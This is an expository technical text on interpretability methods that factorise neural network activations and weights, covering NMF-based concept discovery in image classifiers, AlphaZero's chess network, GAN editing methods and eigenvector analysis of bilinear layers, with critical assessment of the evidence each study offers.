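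These results are useful only to the extent that their assumptions fit the data, and even a familiar assumption like independence can be wrong. Lee and Seung report that when they used ICA to make the coefficients of their face images independent, it returned pictures of whole faces, which they attribute to the parts of a face tending to occur together. In Swimmer, each limb is in only one of four positions at a time, so the sixteen limb pictures are not independent either. NMF separated them because it relies on non-negativity and on each limb position having pixels that no other position uses. The outputs of a ReLU layer are non-negative, so NMF can be applied to them, but a ReLU doesn't give any concept its own neuron or make concepts occur in every combination.

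## Non-negative factors of activations in image networks

NMF of raw pixels works poorly on badly aligned photographs. Alignment matters less for the activations of a trained convolutional network. Each layer computes one number per channel at every position on a grid over the image, and in later layers a channel may respond to something like fur or a wheel wherever it appears. If the layer ends with a ReLU, its activations are non-negative, so NMF can factorise them directly.

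*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) did this with networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The training labels named the object in each photograph but not its parts or where they were.

### Deep Feature Factorization

For one image, a layer's activations form an array of height $h$, width $w$ and $c$ channels. The method has four steps:

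1. Turn the array into a matrix with one row per grid position and one column per channel.
2. Stack the matrices of all $n$ images on top of one another, which gives a matrix $A$ with $nhw$ rows and $c$ columns.
3. Choose a number of factors $k$ and fit $A\approx HW$ with NMF, where $H$ has size $nhw\times k$ and $W$ has size $k\times c$.
4. Cut each column of $H$ into $n$ pieces, one per image, reshape each piece into an $h\times w$ heatmap, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.

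As before, $H$ holds the coefficients and $W$ the building blocks, but their order in the product is reversed because each data point is now a row. Each building block is a row of $W$, which is now a pattern of channels rather than a picture, and its heatmap shows how strongly that pattern is present at each position.

Collins and colleagues used VGG-19, for example. In its last convolutional layer, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels produces a 14 by 14 grid with 512 channels. With five photographs, $A$ has 980 rows and 512 columns, and three factors give three heatmaps per photograph. A factor may be localised in the image but dense over neurons, with a heatmap limited to one region and a pattern that uses most of the 512 channels.

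On photographs of a gymnast, a single factor covered most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. Collins and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy in the network's activations. They ran a separate factorisation for each number of factors, so nothing in the method forced the smaller parts to fall within the larger ones.

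### Why the heatmaps are smooth

The factorisation takes no account of which positions are neighbours, yet the heatmaps consist mostly of connected blobs that look like detected objects. Collins and colleagues point out that shuffling the rows of $A$ only shuffles the rows of $H$ in the same way, even if the shuffle mixes positions from different photographs. If neighbouring positions receive similar coefficients, the similarity must come from the activations.

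NMF does preserve any smoothness it finds there. Once $W$ is fixed, the best coefficients for a position with activations $a$ are the non-negative numbers $h_a$ that bring $h_aW$ closest to $a$. This makes $h_aW$ the projection of $a$ onto a convex cone, and projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart:

$$\lVert h_aW-h_bW\rVert\le\lVert a-b\rVert$$

Neighbours with similar activations therefore get similar reconstructions. They also get similar coefficients, unless the rows of $W$ are close to linearly dependent.

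Neighbouring activations are similar partly because real objects occupy connected regions, and partly because neighbouring positions depend on nearly the same pixels. A position's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect it. The filter sizes and strides of VGG-19 give a receptive field 252 pixels wide in the last convolutional layer, but neighbouring positions are only 16 pixels apart, so their receptive fields share 236 pixels, or about 94% of the width. The effective overlap is smaller, because pixels near the centre of the field have more influence than those at its edge. Enlarging the heatmaps by interpolation smooths them further.

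Overlapping receptive fields could produce smooth blobs within one photograph. One possible control is to factorise the activations of a VGG-19 with random weights, whose receptive fields overlap just as much. Collins and colleagues didn't run a control of this kind, so the smoothness of their heatmaps is weak evidence about what the network learned. The matches across photographs are much better evidence. A factor that covers an elephant's head in one photograph also covers the heads in others, and overlap can't explain this because the photographs share no pixels.

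### How well the heatmaps match labelled parts

Collins and colleagues labelled the parts in five sets of photographs by hand. They turned each factor's heatmaps into masks by keeping roughly the strongest quarter of the values across the set, then computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that a mask and a part share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A part that covers 5% of the image area can score at most about 0.2, however well the heatmap is centred on it. A random mask of the same size would score about 0.04 on that part and 0.14 on a part that covers a quarter of the image area.

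With four factors, the scores ranged from 0.72 for the main building of the Taj Mahal to 0.12 for the people in photographs of pyramids, excluding factors that matched the background. Elephants' heads scored 0.36 and their legs 0.16. The low scores for small parts may come largely from the size of the masks.

The labelling was generous, because a factor received the label of every part that its masks covered by more than half, and its score used all of those parts together. One of two factors for the Statue of Liberty was labelled "torch/base/head". On motorbikes, two of three factors were labelled "wheel", though one heatmap followed the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. So the test supports the claim that many heatmaps follow nameable parts, but it doesn't show that each factor stands for one concept.

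On photographs of cows, the method came close to one trained on part labels, although the team looked at only five of about 140 images to assign its three factors to parts. Its IoU was 0.41 for heads and 0.59 for necks and torsos, compared with 0.42 and 0.61 for the supervised method. The gap was larger for horses' heads, at 0.29 compared with 0.47.

They also used a single factor to locate whole objects from the twenty classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. The CorLoc score is the percentage of predicted boxes whose IoU with a correct box is above 0.5. The average was 42.9, with 79 for cats and 4 for chairs. Each box enclosed the largest connected region of a mask, which imposed some of the spatial coherence that the factorisation does not.

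The best earlier method in the comparison, which used k-means clustering to group the network's channels, averaged 42.0. NMF therefore had little advantage over clustering at finding whole objects, although the clustering method gives only one heatmap and can't separate parts. Collins and colleagues also argue that principal components are hard to interpret because their positive and negative entries cancel, but they did not test this.

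### Factors of a chess network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The network has twenty blocks, each of which outputs 256 channels for every square of the board. They stacked the activations from 10,000 board positions, giving 640,000 rows, and fitted 36 factors per block, or 720 in total. They then drew the coefficients over the board for 50 randomly chosen positions.

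In the first block, one factor marks squares that the player's pieces can reach by moving diagonally up to three squares. Longer moves appear in later blocks, which is expected because each convolution passes information only between adjacent squares. In the third block, another factor's strength on a square depends on how many of the opponent's pieces can move there. A further factor appears to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

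These heatmaps are quite different from the blobs in photographs. The squares a player can reach diagonally may lie all over the board, and a rule of chess groups them together. That pattern would be hard to explain by overlapping receptive fields.

Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have used the wrong number of factors, or that the later factors may be too complex to understand without reference to earlier ones. Another possibility is that the activations at a square no longer describe that square. Drawing the coefficients on a board assumes that they do, but the architecture only encourages this and doesn't enforce it.

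McGrath and colleagues interpreted some of the chess factors by visual inspection. Their interpretations held in most of the randomly selected positions, so they are less likely to reflect a few convenient examples. However, the researchers say an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by intervening on the input. The chess factors may each represent a single concept, but the study does not establish whether each has a separate function.

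### Concepts for one class at a time

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, used NMF to explain why a network assigns images to a particular class. They took all the images the network had put in the class, rightly or wrongly, and cut random crops from them. They ran each crop through the network separately and averaged each channel over the grid, so $A$ has one row per crop. The factorisation is again $A\approx HW$. They call the channel patterns in $W$ concepts, and $H$ gives the strength of each concept in each crop.

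For the class "chain saw", the strongest crops for six concepts seem to show the engine, the blade, people's heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. Overlapping receptive fields can make the crops for a concept look alike here only when two crops come from the same part of a photograph. Jeans and vegetation often appear with a chain saw but are not parts of it, and the network may use them as evidence for the class.

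Late layers tend to merge the concepts within a class, because the classifier only has to separate one class from another. Fel and colleagues deal with this by recursion. If a concept is unclear, they select the 10% of crops where it is strongest, return to an earlier layer and factorise the activations of those crops alone into sub-concepts.

To measure how much a concept matters to the network, they multiply each concept's coefficients by a random number $M_j$ between 0 and 1, reconstruct the activations and record the output $Y$ for the class. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

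$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_i$. The numerator is the variance in the output that remains, on average, when every concept but $i$ is held fixed.

If $Y=M_1+M_2$, each concept has an index of 1/2. If $Y=M_1M_2$, each has an index of 4/7, and the two add up to more than 1 because each concept's effect depends on the other. Fel and colleagues use the indices to rank concepts. The sum could also partially test whether the concepts are disentangled in the sense of having separate functions, because it equals 1 only when they contribute to $Y$ without interacting.

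Removing the most important concepts first lowered the class score faster with this ranking than with an older gradient-based one. The same was true when the concepts came from principal or independent components instead of NMF. This is good evidence for the ranking, but not a reason to prefer NMF.

### What people could do with the concepts

The main experiment tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants saw images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output on new images. The utility score divides their accuracy by that of people who received no explanations.

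On telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT had a utility of 1.53. Participants predicted the network's answers correctly 91% to 97% of the time in the three sessions, compared with 56% to 66% without explanations. The best of the ordinary heatmap methods, which show where important pixels are but not what they represent, reached 1.34. On a dataset of leaves, CRAFT was only slightly ahead, at 1.15 to 1.13. On two species of fox its utility was 0.87, meaning that people predicted the network's answers less well than those who had no explanation.

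The study also included ACE, an earlier method that divides images into segments and clusters their activations. ACE assigns each segment to a single concept, as vector quantisation would, whereas NMF lets a crop contain several. ACE scored 1.15, 1.05 and 0.78. A version of CRAFT without maps of where each concept occurs, which is the fairer comparison, scored 1.38, 1.12 and 0.88. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from NMF, because ACE also fills the area around each segment with a constant colour and discards outliers.

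A separate experiment tested whether the concepts are coherent. Participants saw five crops from one class, four of which shared a concept, and had to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time with concepts and 75% with sub-concepts, while the 37 other participants were right 61% of the time with concepts and 67% with sub-concepts. The improvement with sub-concepts was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

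The odd-one-out test gives some evidence about monosemanticity, because the odd crop is easier to spot when the strongest crops for a concept have one thing in common. The test doesn't cover crops where the concept is weaker. In another test, participants judged a sub-concept to be a better match for a crop than its parent about three quarters of the time. That result is less informative, because almost any smaller group of similar images would seem a better match than the larger group containing it.

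### Keeping the classifier's predictions

All these importance scores come from perturbing $HW$, which only approximates the activations $A$. If the classifier gives a different answer for $HW$ than for $A$, the scores describe a prediction that the network didn't make. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen often. They took images that a network had classified correctly, replaced the activations with the NMF reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. For images of trains, CRAFT's reconstruction left only 40% of the predictions correct.

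Plain NMF minimises the squared error over all channels, but the channels that vary most aren't necessarily the ones that most affect the classifier's output. Suppose an activation is $(10,1)$ and its reconstruction is $(10,0)$. The squared error is only about 1% of the activation's squared length. But if the correct class's logit minus the other class's is $4x_2-2$, where $x_2$ is the second channel, this difference changes from 2 to −2, and the probability of the correct class falls from 88% to 12%.

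Bhusal and colleagues add a penalty for such changes:

$$\min_{H,W\ge0}\;\tfrac12\lVert A-HW\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\Vert\,p(HW)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's predicted probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They compared FACE with CRAFT and another NMF method, ICE, using 25 concepts each. The table shows the remaining divergence (lower is better) and a deletion score (higher means accuracy falls sooner as they remove the most important concepts).

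| Images and network | Divergence, CRAFT | Divergence, FACE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.793 | 0.296 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.592 | 0.649 |

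The lower divergence is expected, since FACE minimises it directly. The deletion scores are more informative because they aren't part of the objective, and they show that the leading FACE concepts have a larger causal effect on the prediction, at least on ImageNet and COCO. FACE also kept every prediction correct in the reconstruction test where CRAFT failed on trains.

The match is still approximate. By Pinsker's inequality, which Bhusal and colleagues use to justify the penalty, a divergence of 0.22 allows up to a third of the probability to move between classes. The penalty also needs tuning. They used a $\lambda$ of $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and COCO but $10^5$ for CelebA, whose classifier had only four classes.

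Bhusal and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues and present agreement with the classifier as the extra assumption that unsupervised disentanglement requires. But the penalty depends on $H$ and $W$ only through their product, so two non-negative factorisations with the same product have the same penalty, even when one has localised factors and the other dense ones. For the 2 by 2 matrix with entries 2 and 1, for example, a range of factors gave the same $V$. The penalty changes which product NMF finds, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in how to split that product into concepts.

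The concepts can also become less intuitive. For images of people with grey hair, CRAFT's leading concept highlights hair, whereas FACE's highlights facial features. The network may well use those features. Bhusal and colleagues did no human study and say that the penalty's effect on interpretability remains unexplored.

### Separating style from geometry in image generators

A researcher can change a factor in an image generator and look at the resulting image. The two studies here used generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image through a series of convolutional layers. It learns to produce images that a second network, trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, classifies as real.

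An earlier method, GANSpace, flattened a layer's activations into one long vector and applied PCA, so each principal component could mix colours with positions. *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) kept channel, height and width as separate indices and computed an orthogonal basis for each, which is a form of Tucker decomposition.

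A channel direction $u$ adds $\alpha u_c$ to channel $c$ at every position, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A height direction $v$ adds $\alpha v_y$ to every channel in row $y$, and a width direction $q$ does the same for columns. An edit can also combine all three by adding $\alpha u_cv_yq_x$. A regression then converts the change in activations into a change in the latent code, and the generator draws a new image from the edited code.

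For generated faces, one channel direction changed hair colour, one height direction tilted the head up or down, and one width direction turned it sideways. Combinations of directions produced changes such as a larger forehead. Each single direction is dense over the image, meaning that it changes the activations across all or nearly all of the grid.

To test for leakage between these three attributes, Oldfield and colleagues generated 100 faces and edited each of them in three ways. A commercial face-analysis service then estimated hair colour, tilt and turn in all 400 images. Let $a_{ij}$ be the average change in attribute $i$ when they edit attribute $j$, and let $\hat a_{ij}$ be the same number after normalising each column. Their score is the mean of the off-diagonal entries:

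$$\mathrm{MOD}=\frac{1}{N^2-N}\sum_{i\ne j}\hat a_{ij}$$

with $N=3$. If each edit changes only its own attribute, the score is 0. If the columns sum to 1 and every edit changes all three attributes equally, it is 1/3. Their method scored lower than GANSpace and two other methods. With GANSpace, for instance, the direction that tilted the head also changed the hair colour.

This test addresses disentanglement, in the sense of one factor per cause of variation, more directly than any of the tests on classifiers. But it is narrow. The team picked the three directions by hand, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of each basis, and an edit could change something the service doesn't estimate.

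### Parts and appearances

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, looked for factors that allow edits to one part of an image. Let $Z_i$ be the activations for image $i$, with one row per channel and one column per grid position. They approximate it by

$$Z_i\approx B\Lambda_iP^{\top},\qquad P\ge0$$

Each column of $P$ is a part, meaning a non-negative map over the grid that all the images share. Each column of $B$ is an appearance, a pattern of channels whose entries can have either sign. The entry of $\Lambda_i$ in row $j$ and column $k$ gives the amount of appearance $j$ in part $k$ of image $i$. Only $P$ has a sign constraint, so the factorisation is semi-non-negative. Researchers have also applied this idea to language models.

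They set $\Lambda_i=B^{\top}Z_iP$, so the objective becomes

$$\min_{B,\,P\ge0}\sum_i\lVert Z_i-BB^{\top}Z_iPP^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

A good reconstruction then favours orthogonal columns in both matrices. Non-negative columns can be orthogonal only if they don't overlap, so the parts tend to occupy separate regions. As in Deep Feature Factorization, those regions need not be connected, because shuffling the grid the same way in every image would only shuffle the rows of $P$.

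The appearances are less well determined than the parts. If the columns of $P$ are exactly orthonormal, multiplying $P$ by a rotation matrix would create negative entries unless it only reorders the parts. Multiplying $B$ by any rotation matrix leaves $BB^{\top}$ unchanged, so the objective has the same value whether an appearance means "background" or a mixture of background and skin. Even so, Oldfield and colleagues frequently found a background appearance in all five generators they studied, and they could use it to remove objects from pictures. They start the optimisation of $B$ from an SVD, and they credit this choice for the prominent concepts in its first few columns.

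A fixed set of parts $P$ works best if the images are aligned, as portraits usually are. For other images, Oldfield and colleagues adjust $P$ to each image in a few extra steps.

To edit part $k$, they add a multiple of $b_jp_k^{\top}$ to the activations, where $b_j$ is an appearance and $p_k$ the part, and run the remaining layers. They measured how well the change stays inside a chosen region with a ratio called ROIR:

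$$\mathrm{ROIR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert(1-M)*(X_i-X_i')\rVert}{\lVert M*(X_i-X_i')\rVert}$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_i'$ are the images before and after the edit, $M$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $*$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A lower score means a more local edit. They computed the score on 10,000 faces for each edit and compared PandA with methods that change the latent code or the generator's style settings.

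| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 |
| LowRankGAN | 1.78 | 5.07 | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

PandA's edits were the most local in every case, but although they were concentrated in the region, they also changed the rest of the image. A score near 1 means that the total change outside the region is about as large as the total change inside. If the region fills 5% of the image, a uniform change to the whole picture would score about 4.4 with the usual Euclidean norm. A score of 1 would mean that the average squared change per pixel is 19 times larger inside the region than outside.

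Much of this locality arises because PandA adds activations only where the part is nonzero, whereas a change to the latent code can affect the whole image. Oldfield and colleagues note that a user can also edit a region drawn by hand. Such an edit might be just as local without any learned part. The ratio supports the claim that the edits are localised in pixels, but it doesn't test whether the parts correspond to separate causes of variation.

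In some images, keeping edits local conflicts with isolating separate causes. Oldfield and colleagues report that removing a tree from a picture leaves its shadow on the ground. A factor for the presence of the tree would have to change both the tree and its shadow, so it would score worse on ROIR.

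## Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer trained on images and text

Decomposing a layer's activations shows which patterns the layer contains but not how the next layer's weights combine them. This is hard to work out in an ordinary ReLU layer because the input determines which neurons are set to zero. A bilinear layer has no ReLU, and each of its outputs is a quadratic function of the input with fixed coefficients. Pearce and colleagues could therefore decompose the weights directly, first in classifiers of small images and then in language models.

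### From two weight matrices to a list of eigenvectors

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices of the same size, $W$ and $V$. It multiplies the input $x$ by each of them, then multiplies the two results element by element:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

Write $W_a$ and $V_a$ for row $a$ of each matrix. Hidden unit $a$ then computes

$$g_a(x)=(W_a\cdot x)(V_a\cdot x)=\sum_{i,j}W_{ai}V_{aj}\,x_ix_j$$

The coefficients $B_{aij}=W_{ai}V_{aj}$ form a tensor with three indices, one for the hidden unit and two for a pair of inputs.

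The network's final outputs, such as its score for the digit 5, are weighted sums of the hidden units. If unit $a$ has weight $u_a$ in one of these outputs, that output equals

$$x^{\top}Qx,\qquad Q=\sum_a u_a\,W_aV_a^{\top}$$

where $W_a$ and $V_a$ now stand for columns. Pearce and colleagues call $Q$ an interaction matrix, because $Q_{ij}$ is the weight of the product $x_ix_j$. Since $x_ix_j$ and $x_jx_i$ are the same number, only the sum $Q_{ij}+Q_{ji}$ affects the output. We can therefore replace $Q$ with $(Q+Q^{\top})/2$, which is symmetric, without changing the output for any input.

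Every real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1, so

$$Q=\sum_i\lambda_i\,v_iv_i^{\top},\qquad x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each term is the squared dot product of the input and one eigenvector, multiplied by the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue's sign therefore determines whether the term can raise or lower the output. Keeping the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the closest approximation to $Q$ with that many terms.

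Few current language models use bilinear layers, and *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes them as an unconventional design choice. They seem to increase loss only slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories and reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common layer that passes one of the two products through a nonlinearity. With equal training time instead of equal data, SwiGLU reached 1.336. They also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model by gradually removing the nonlinearity during further training, which left its loss about 0.05 higher than a comparison model's.

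### A product of two inputs

Suppose a layer has a single hidden unit with $W_1=(1,0)$ and $V_1=(0,1)$, so its output is $x_1x_2$. The symmetric interaction matrix and its eigenvectors are

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\;\lambda_1=\tfrac12,\qquad v_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1),\;\lambda_2=-\tfrac12$$

and the decomposition is

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

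The hidden unit multiplies two directions that each have a Hoyer density of 0, but both eigenvectors have a density of 1. If the two inputs were pixels at opposite corners of a digit image, each eigenvector would have only two nonzero pixels out of 784, but it would show both corners.

The eigenvectors also do not separate the computation into independent functions. For the input $(1,0)$, the first term contributes $+\tfrac14$ and the second $-\tfrac14$, which gives the correct output of 0. Deleting the second term changes this output to $\tfrac14$. The two terms add without interacting, but neither performs its own function that one could remove while leaving another intact.

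The same thing happens whenever a unit multiplies two different patterns. If $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the product $(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)$ has eigenvectors along $a+b$ and $a-b$, with eigenvalues $(c+1)/2$ and $(c-1)/2$. Two eigenvalues with opposite signs and nearly equal magnitudes may therefore indicate that the layer is multiplying two nearly orthogonal patterns, in which case each eigenvector contains both patterns.

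### Strokes, whole digits and edges

The image classifiers map the pixels linearly to a shorter vector, the embedding, before the bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues draw an eigenvector by projecting it back to pixels through the embedding weights, colouring positive values blue and negative values red. The overall sign is arbitrary because the eigenvector's dot product with the embedded image is squared. An image activates the eigenvector if it matches either the blue regions or the red regions, but the two contributions cancel if it matches both.

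For handwritten digits, the top positive eigenvector of each class either emphasises a curve segment specific to that digit, such as the bottom of the 2, or resembles a typical whole digit. Negative eigenvectors tend to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one. The first negative eigenvector of the 4 shows a pattern that would probably make the image a 9.

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the top eigenvectors are localised edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs. Because its response is squared, an eigenvector with a blue strip next to a red strip responds when either side is bright and the other is dark. It barely responds when both are equally bright.

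How local the factors look also depends on which ones researchers show. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) ranked the eigenvectors by average activation on the data instead of by eigenvalue in an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*. They note that this favours more complete pictures, because those overlap more with the inputs. Many of their factors for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resemble the full digit.

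A picture of a single eigenvector can be misleading even when it looks clear. In the same paper, the images that most strongly activated the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The first negative eigenvector for 1 detects a horizontal line in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels this response. In another case, a badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8. The classifier still chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 far less than the scores for the other digits.

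### Noise and stray pixels

Without regularisation to discourage overfitting, the eigenvectors have large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Adding random noise to every pixel during training largely removes these weights. The resulting eigenvectors look more like digits, and Pearce and colleagues measured a smaller effective number of pixels in them.

In the workshop experiments, adding noise at every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Combining the noise with weight decay, which penalises large weights, gave cleaner pictures but the same accuracy as no regularisation. Networks that classify equally well can therefore have quite different eigenvectors, and some of the locality comes from the training procedure.

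The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. The main text of the later paper links more noise to a lower-rank spectrum, but measurements in the appendix show that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. In the appendix, Pearce and colleagues suggest that noise makes the eigenvectors more specialised.

Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels produced several eigenvectors for the same pattern in different places. Rotating the images made the features broader. Neither change stopped the network from overfitting pixels near the edge, and neither did adding smooth, spatially correlated noise, although one might expect such noise to encourage smooth features.

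### Agreement between training runs

Pearce and colleagues trained networks of each size five times and compared the top eigenvectors for each digit. The average cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, and was higher for larger networks. Two random vectors of 784 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.03, ignoring sign, though that is a lenient baseline for pictures of the same digit.

This stability is weak evidence that each eigenvector is a single part. Two networks that compute $x_1x_2$ exactly, with the same embedding, have the same interaction matrix whatever their hidden units are. They therefore have the same two eigenvectors, each of which mixes $x_1$ and $x_2$. Agreement between runs mainly shows that the networks have learned similar functions.

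They must also have similar embeddings. Suppose one network has an embedding that outputs $(s\,x_1,\;x_2/s)$ for some positive number $s$, followed by a unit that multiplies the two values. Its output is $x_1x_2$ for every $s$. Projected back to the inputs, however, its eigenvectors are proportional to $(s,1/s)$ and $(s,-1/s)$:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\left(sx_1+\tfrac{x_2}{s}\right)^2-\tfrac14\left(sx_1-\tfrac{x_2}{s}\right)^2$$

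For $s=2$, both drawings give $x_1$ four times the weight of $x_2$, and their density falls from 1 to about 0.51. The function and the number of units stay the same. This is another case of basis freedom, because there is no nonlinearity between the embedding and the bilinear layer. In this example, weight decay favours $s=1$ because it penalises $s^2+1/s^2$, so regularisation may partly explain why different runs agree.

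The patterns also persist when the architecture changes. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) passed one of the two products through a mild nonlinearity to improve training. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, and the rest had at least 0.5. However, the output of such a layer is not exactly quadratic, so its eigenvectors only approximate what it computes.

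### Truncation

Most of the eigenvalues are close to zero. The workshop networks had 300 dimensions, but keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. For the later networks, Pearce and colleagues report that keeping a few eigenvectors reduced accuracy by only about 0.01%.

These results show that the classifier uses relatively few directions, so it is practical to inspect all of them. However, each direction may still mix separate features, which these results don't rule out. For example, if the output is $x_1x_2$ and there are 300 inputs, two eigenvectors reproduce the output exactly, but each mixes $x_1$ and $x_2$.

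### Recovering a hidden target image

Tests with a known answer are more informative. Pearce and colleagues used one from a 2023 challenge by Stephen Casper, in which researchers had to find the rule behind a trained classifier's labels. The classifier labelled an image "true" if it was very similar to one particular handwritten 1, or to that same 1 with light and dark reversed. The challenge's network was not bilinear, so the team trained a bilinear network on the same task.

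They decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs and consistently found one large positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvector showed the target image and was sufficient for the task. A single eigenvector can detect both versions because of the square. If $t$ is the target and the entries of $v$ sum to zero, then

$$v\cdot(1-t)=-\,v\cdot t$$

where $1-t$ is the reversed image, so both give the same value of $(v\cdot x)^2$. Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit peculiarities of the training data, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation.

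The network also needed biases, constants added to $Wx$ and $Vx$, to learn a similarity threshold. Without them, it learned quadratic patterns that generalised poorly. Pearce and colleagues included the biases in the decomposition by appending a 1 to the input.

This is good evidence that the method can find a rule without any images. But the rule has almost exactly the form of one squared overlap, so a rule that required two separate strokes would have been a harder test.

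### Why the adversarial masks needed a pseudoinverse

Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors have a causal effect by building patterns that push the classifier towards a chosen digit when added to an image. The eigenvectors themselves are not specific enough for this because eigenvectors for different digits overlap.

For example, let $v_1=(1,0)$ belong to one digit and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$ to another. Adding $v_1$ to an image changes its overlap with $v_1$ by 1 and its overlap with $v_2$ by 0.6. The mask $m_1=(1,-0.75)$ changes the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, since $0.6-0.8\times0.75=0$. The pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that are not square, gives such masks for a larger set of eigenvectors. If $m_i$ is the mask for eigenvector $i$, then

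$$v_j\cdot m_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } i=j\\0&\text{if } i\ne j\end{cases}$$

as long as the eigenvectors are linearly independent. Pearce and colleagues applied this to the top ten positive eigenvectors.

The masks for the top three eigenvectors of the digit 3 lowered accuracy more than shuffled versions did and made the network misclassify more images as 3s, even though it had been trained with noise. In a network trained without noise, a mask still caused misclassifications when applied only to pixels near the edge that are active in fewer than 1% of images. The stray pixels in the unregularised eigenvectors therefore affect the output.

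Each mask isolates its eigenvector only from the others in the chosen set, and its effect depends on the image. Adding $\alpha m_i$ to $x$ changes the term for $v_i$ from $\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^2$ to $\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x+\alpha)^2$. If $v_i\cdot x$ is negative, a small positive $\alpha$ makes the term smaller in magnitude.

### Negation in a small language model

For language models, Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations before and after the bilinear layers and used the autoencoders' latents as input and output features. The choice of outputs to explain therefore depends on data.

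The main example comes from a six-layer language model with about 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. One output feature in its fourth layer, called "not-good", is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. A second feature, called "not-bad", does the same for negative words, and its direction is nearly opposite to the first, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

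The strongest interactions that produce the not-good feature are between negation features and negative-sentiment features. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output is large only when both are present. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) describes this as an AND operation.

The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, as expected for a product of two nearly orthogonal directions. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. If a negation feature is also present, the positive eigenvector dominates. As with $x_1x_2$, each eigenvector mixes the two readable concepts, negation and sentiment.

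When the feature is active, the two eigenvectors predict its strength with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 at large activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows what the method can find but not how often it finds such circuits.

### How many features have low rank

They also measured the correlation across many output features in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. When they included only inputs on which a feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained.

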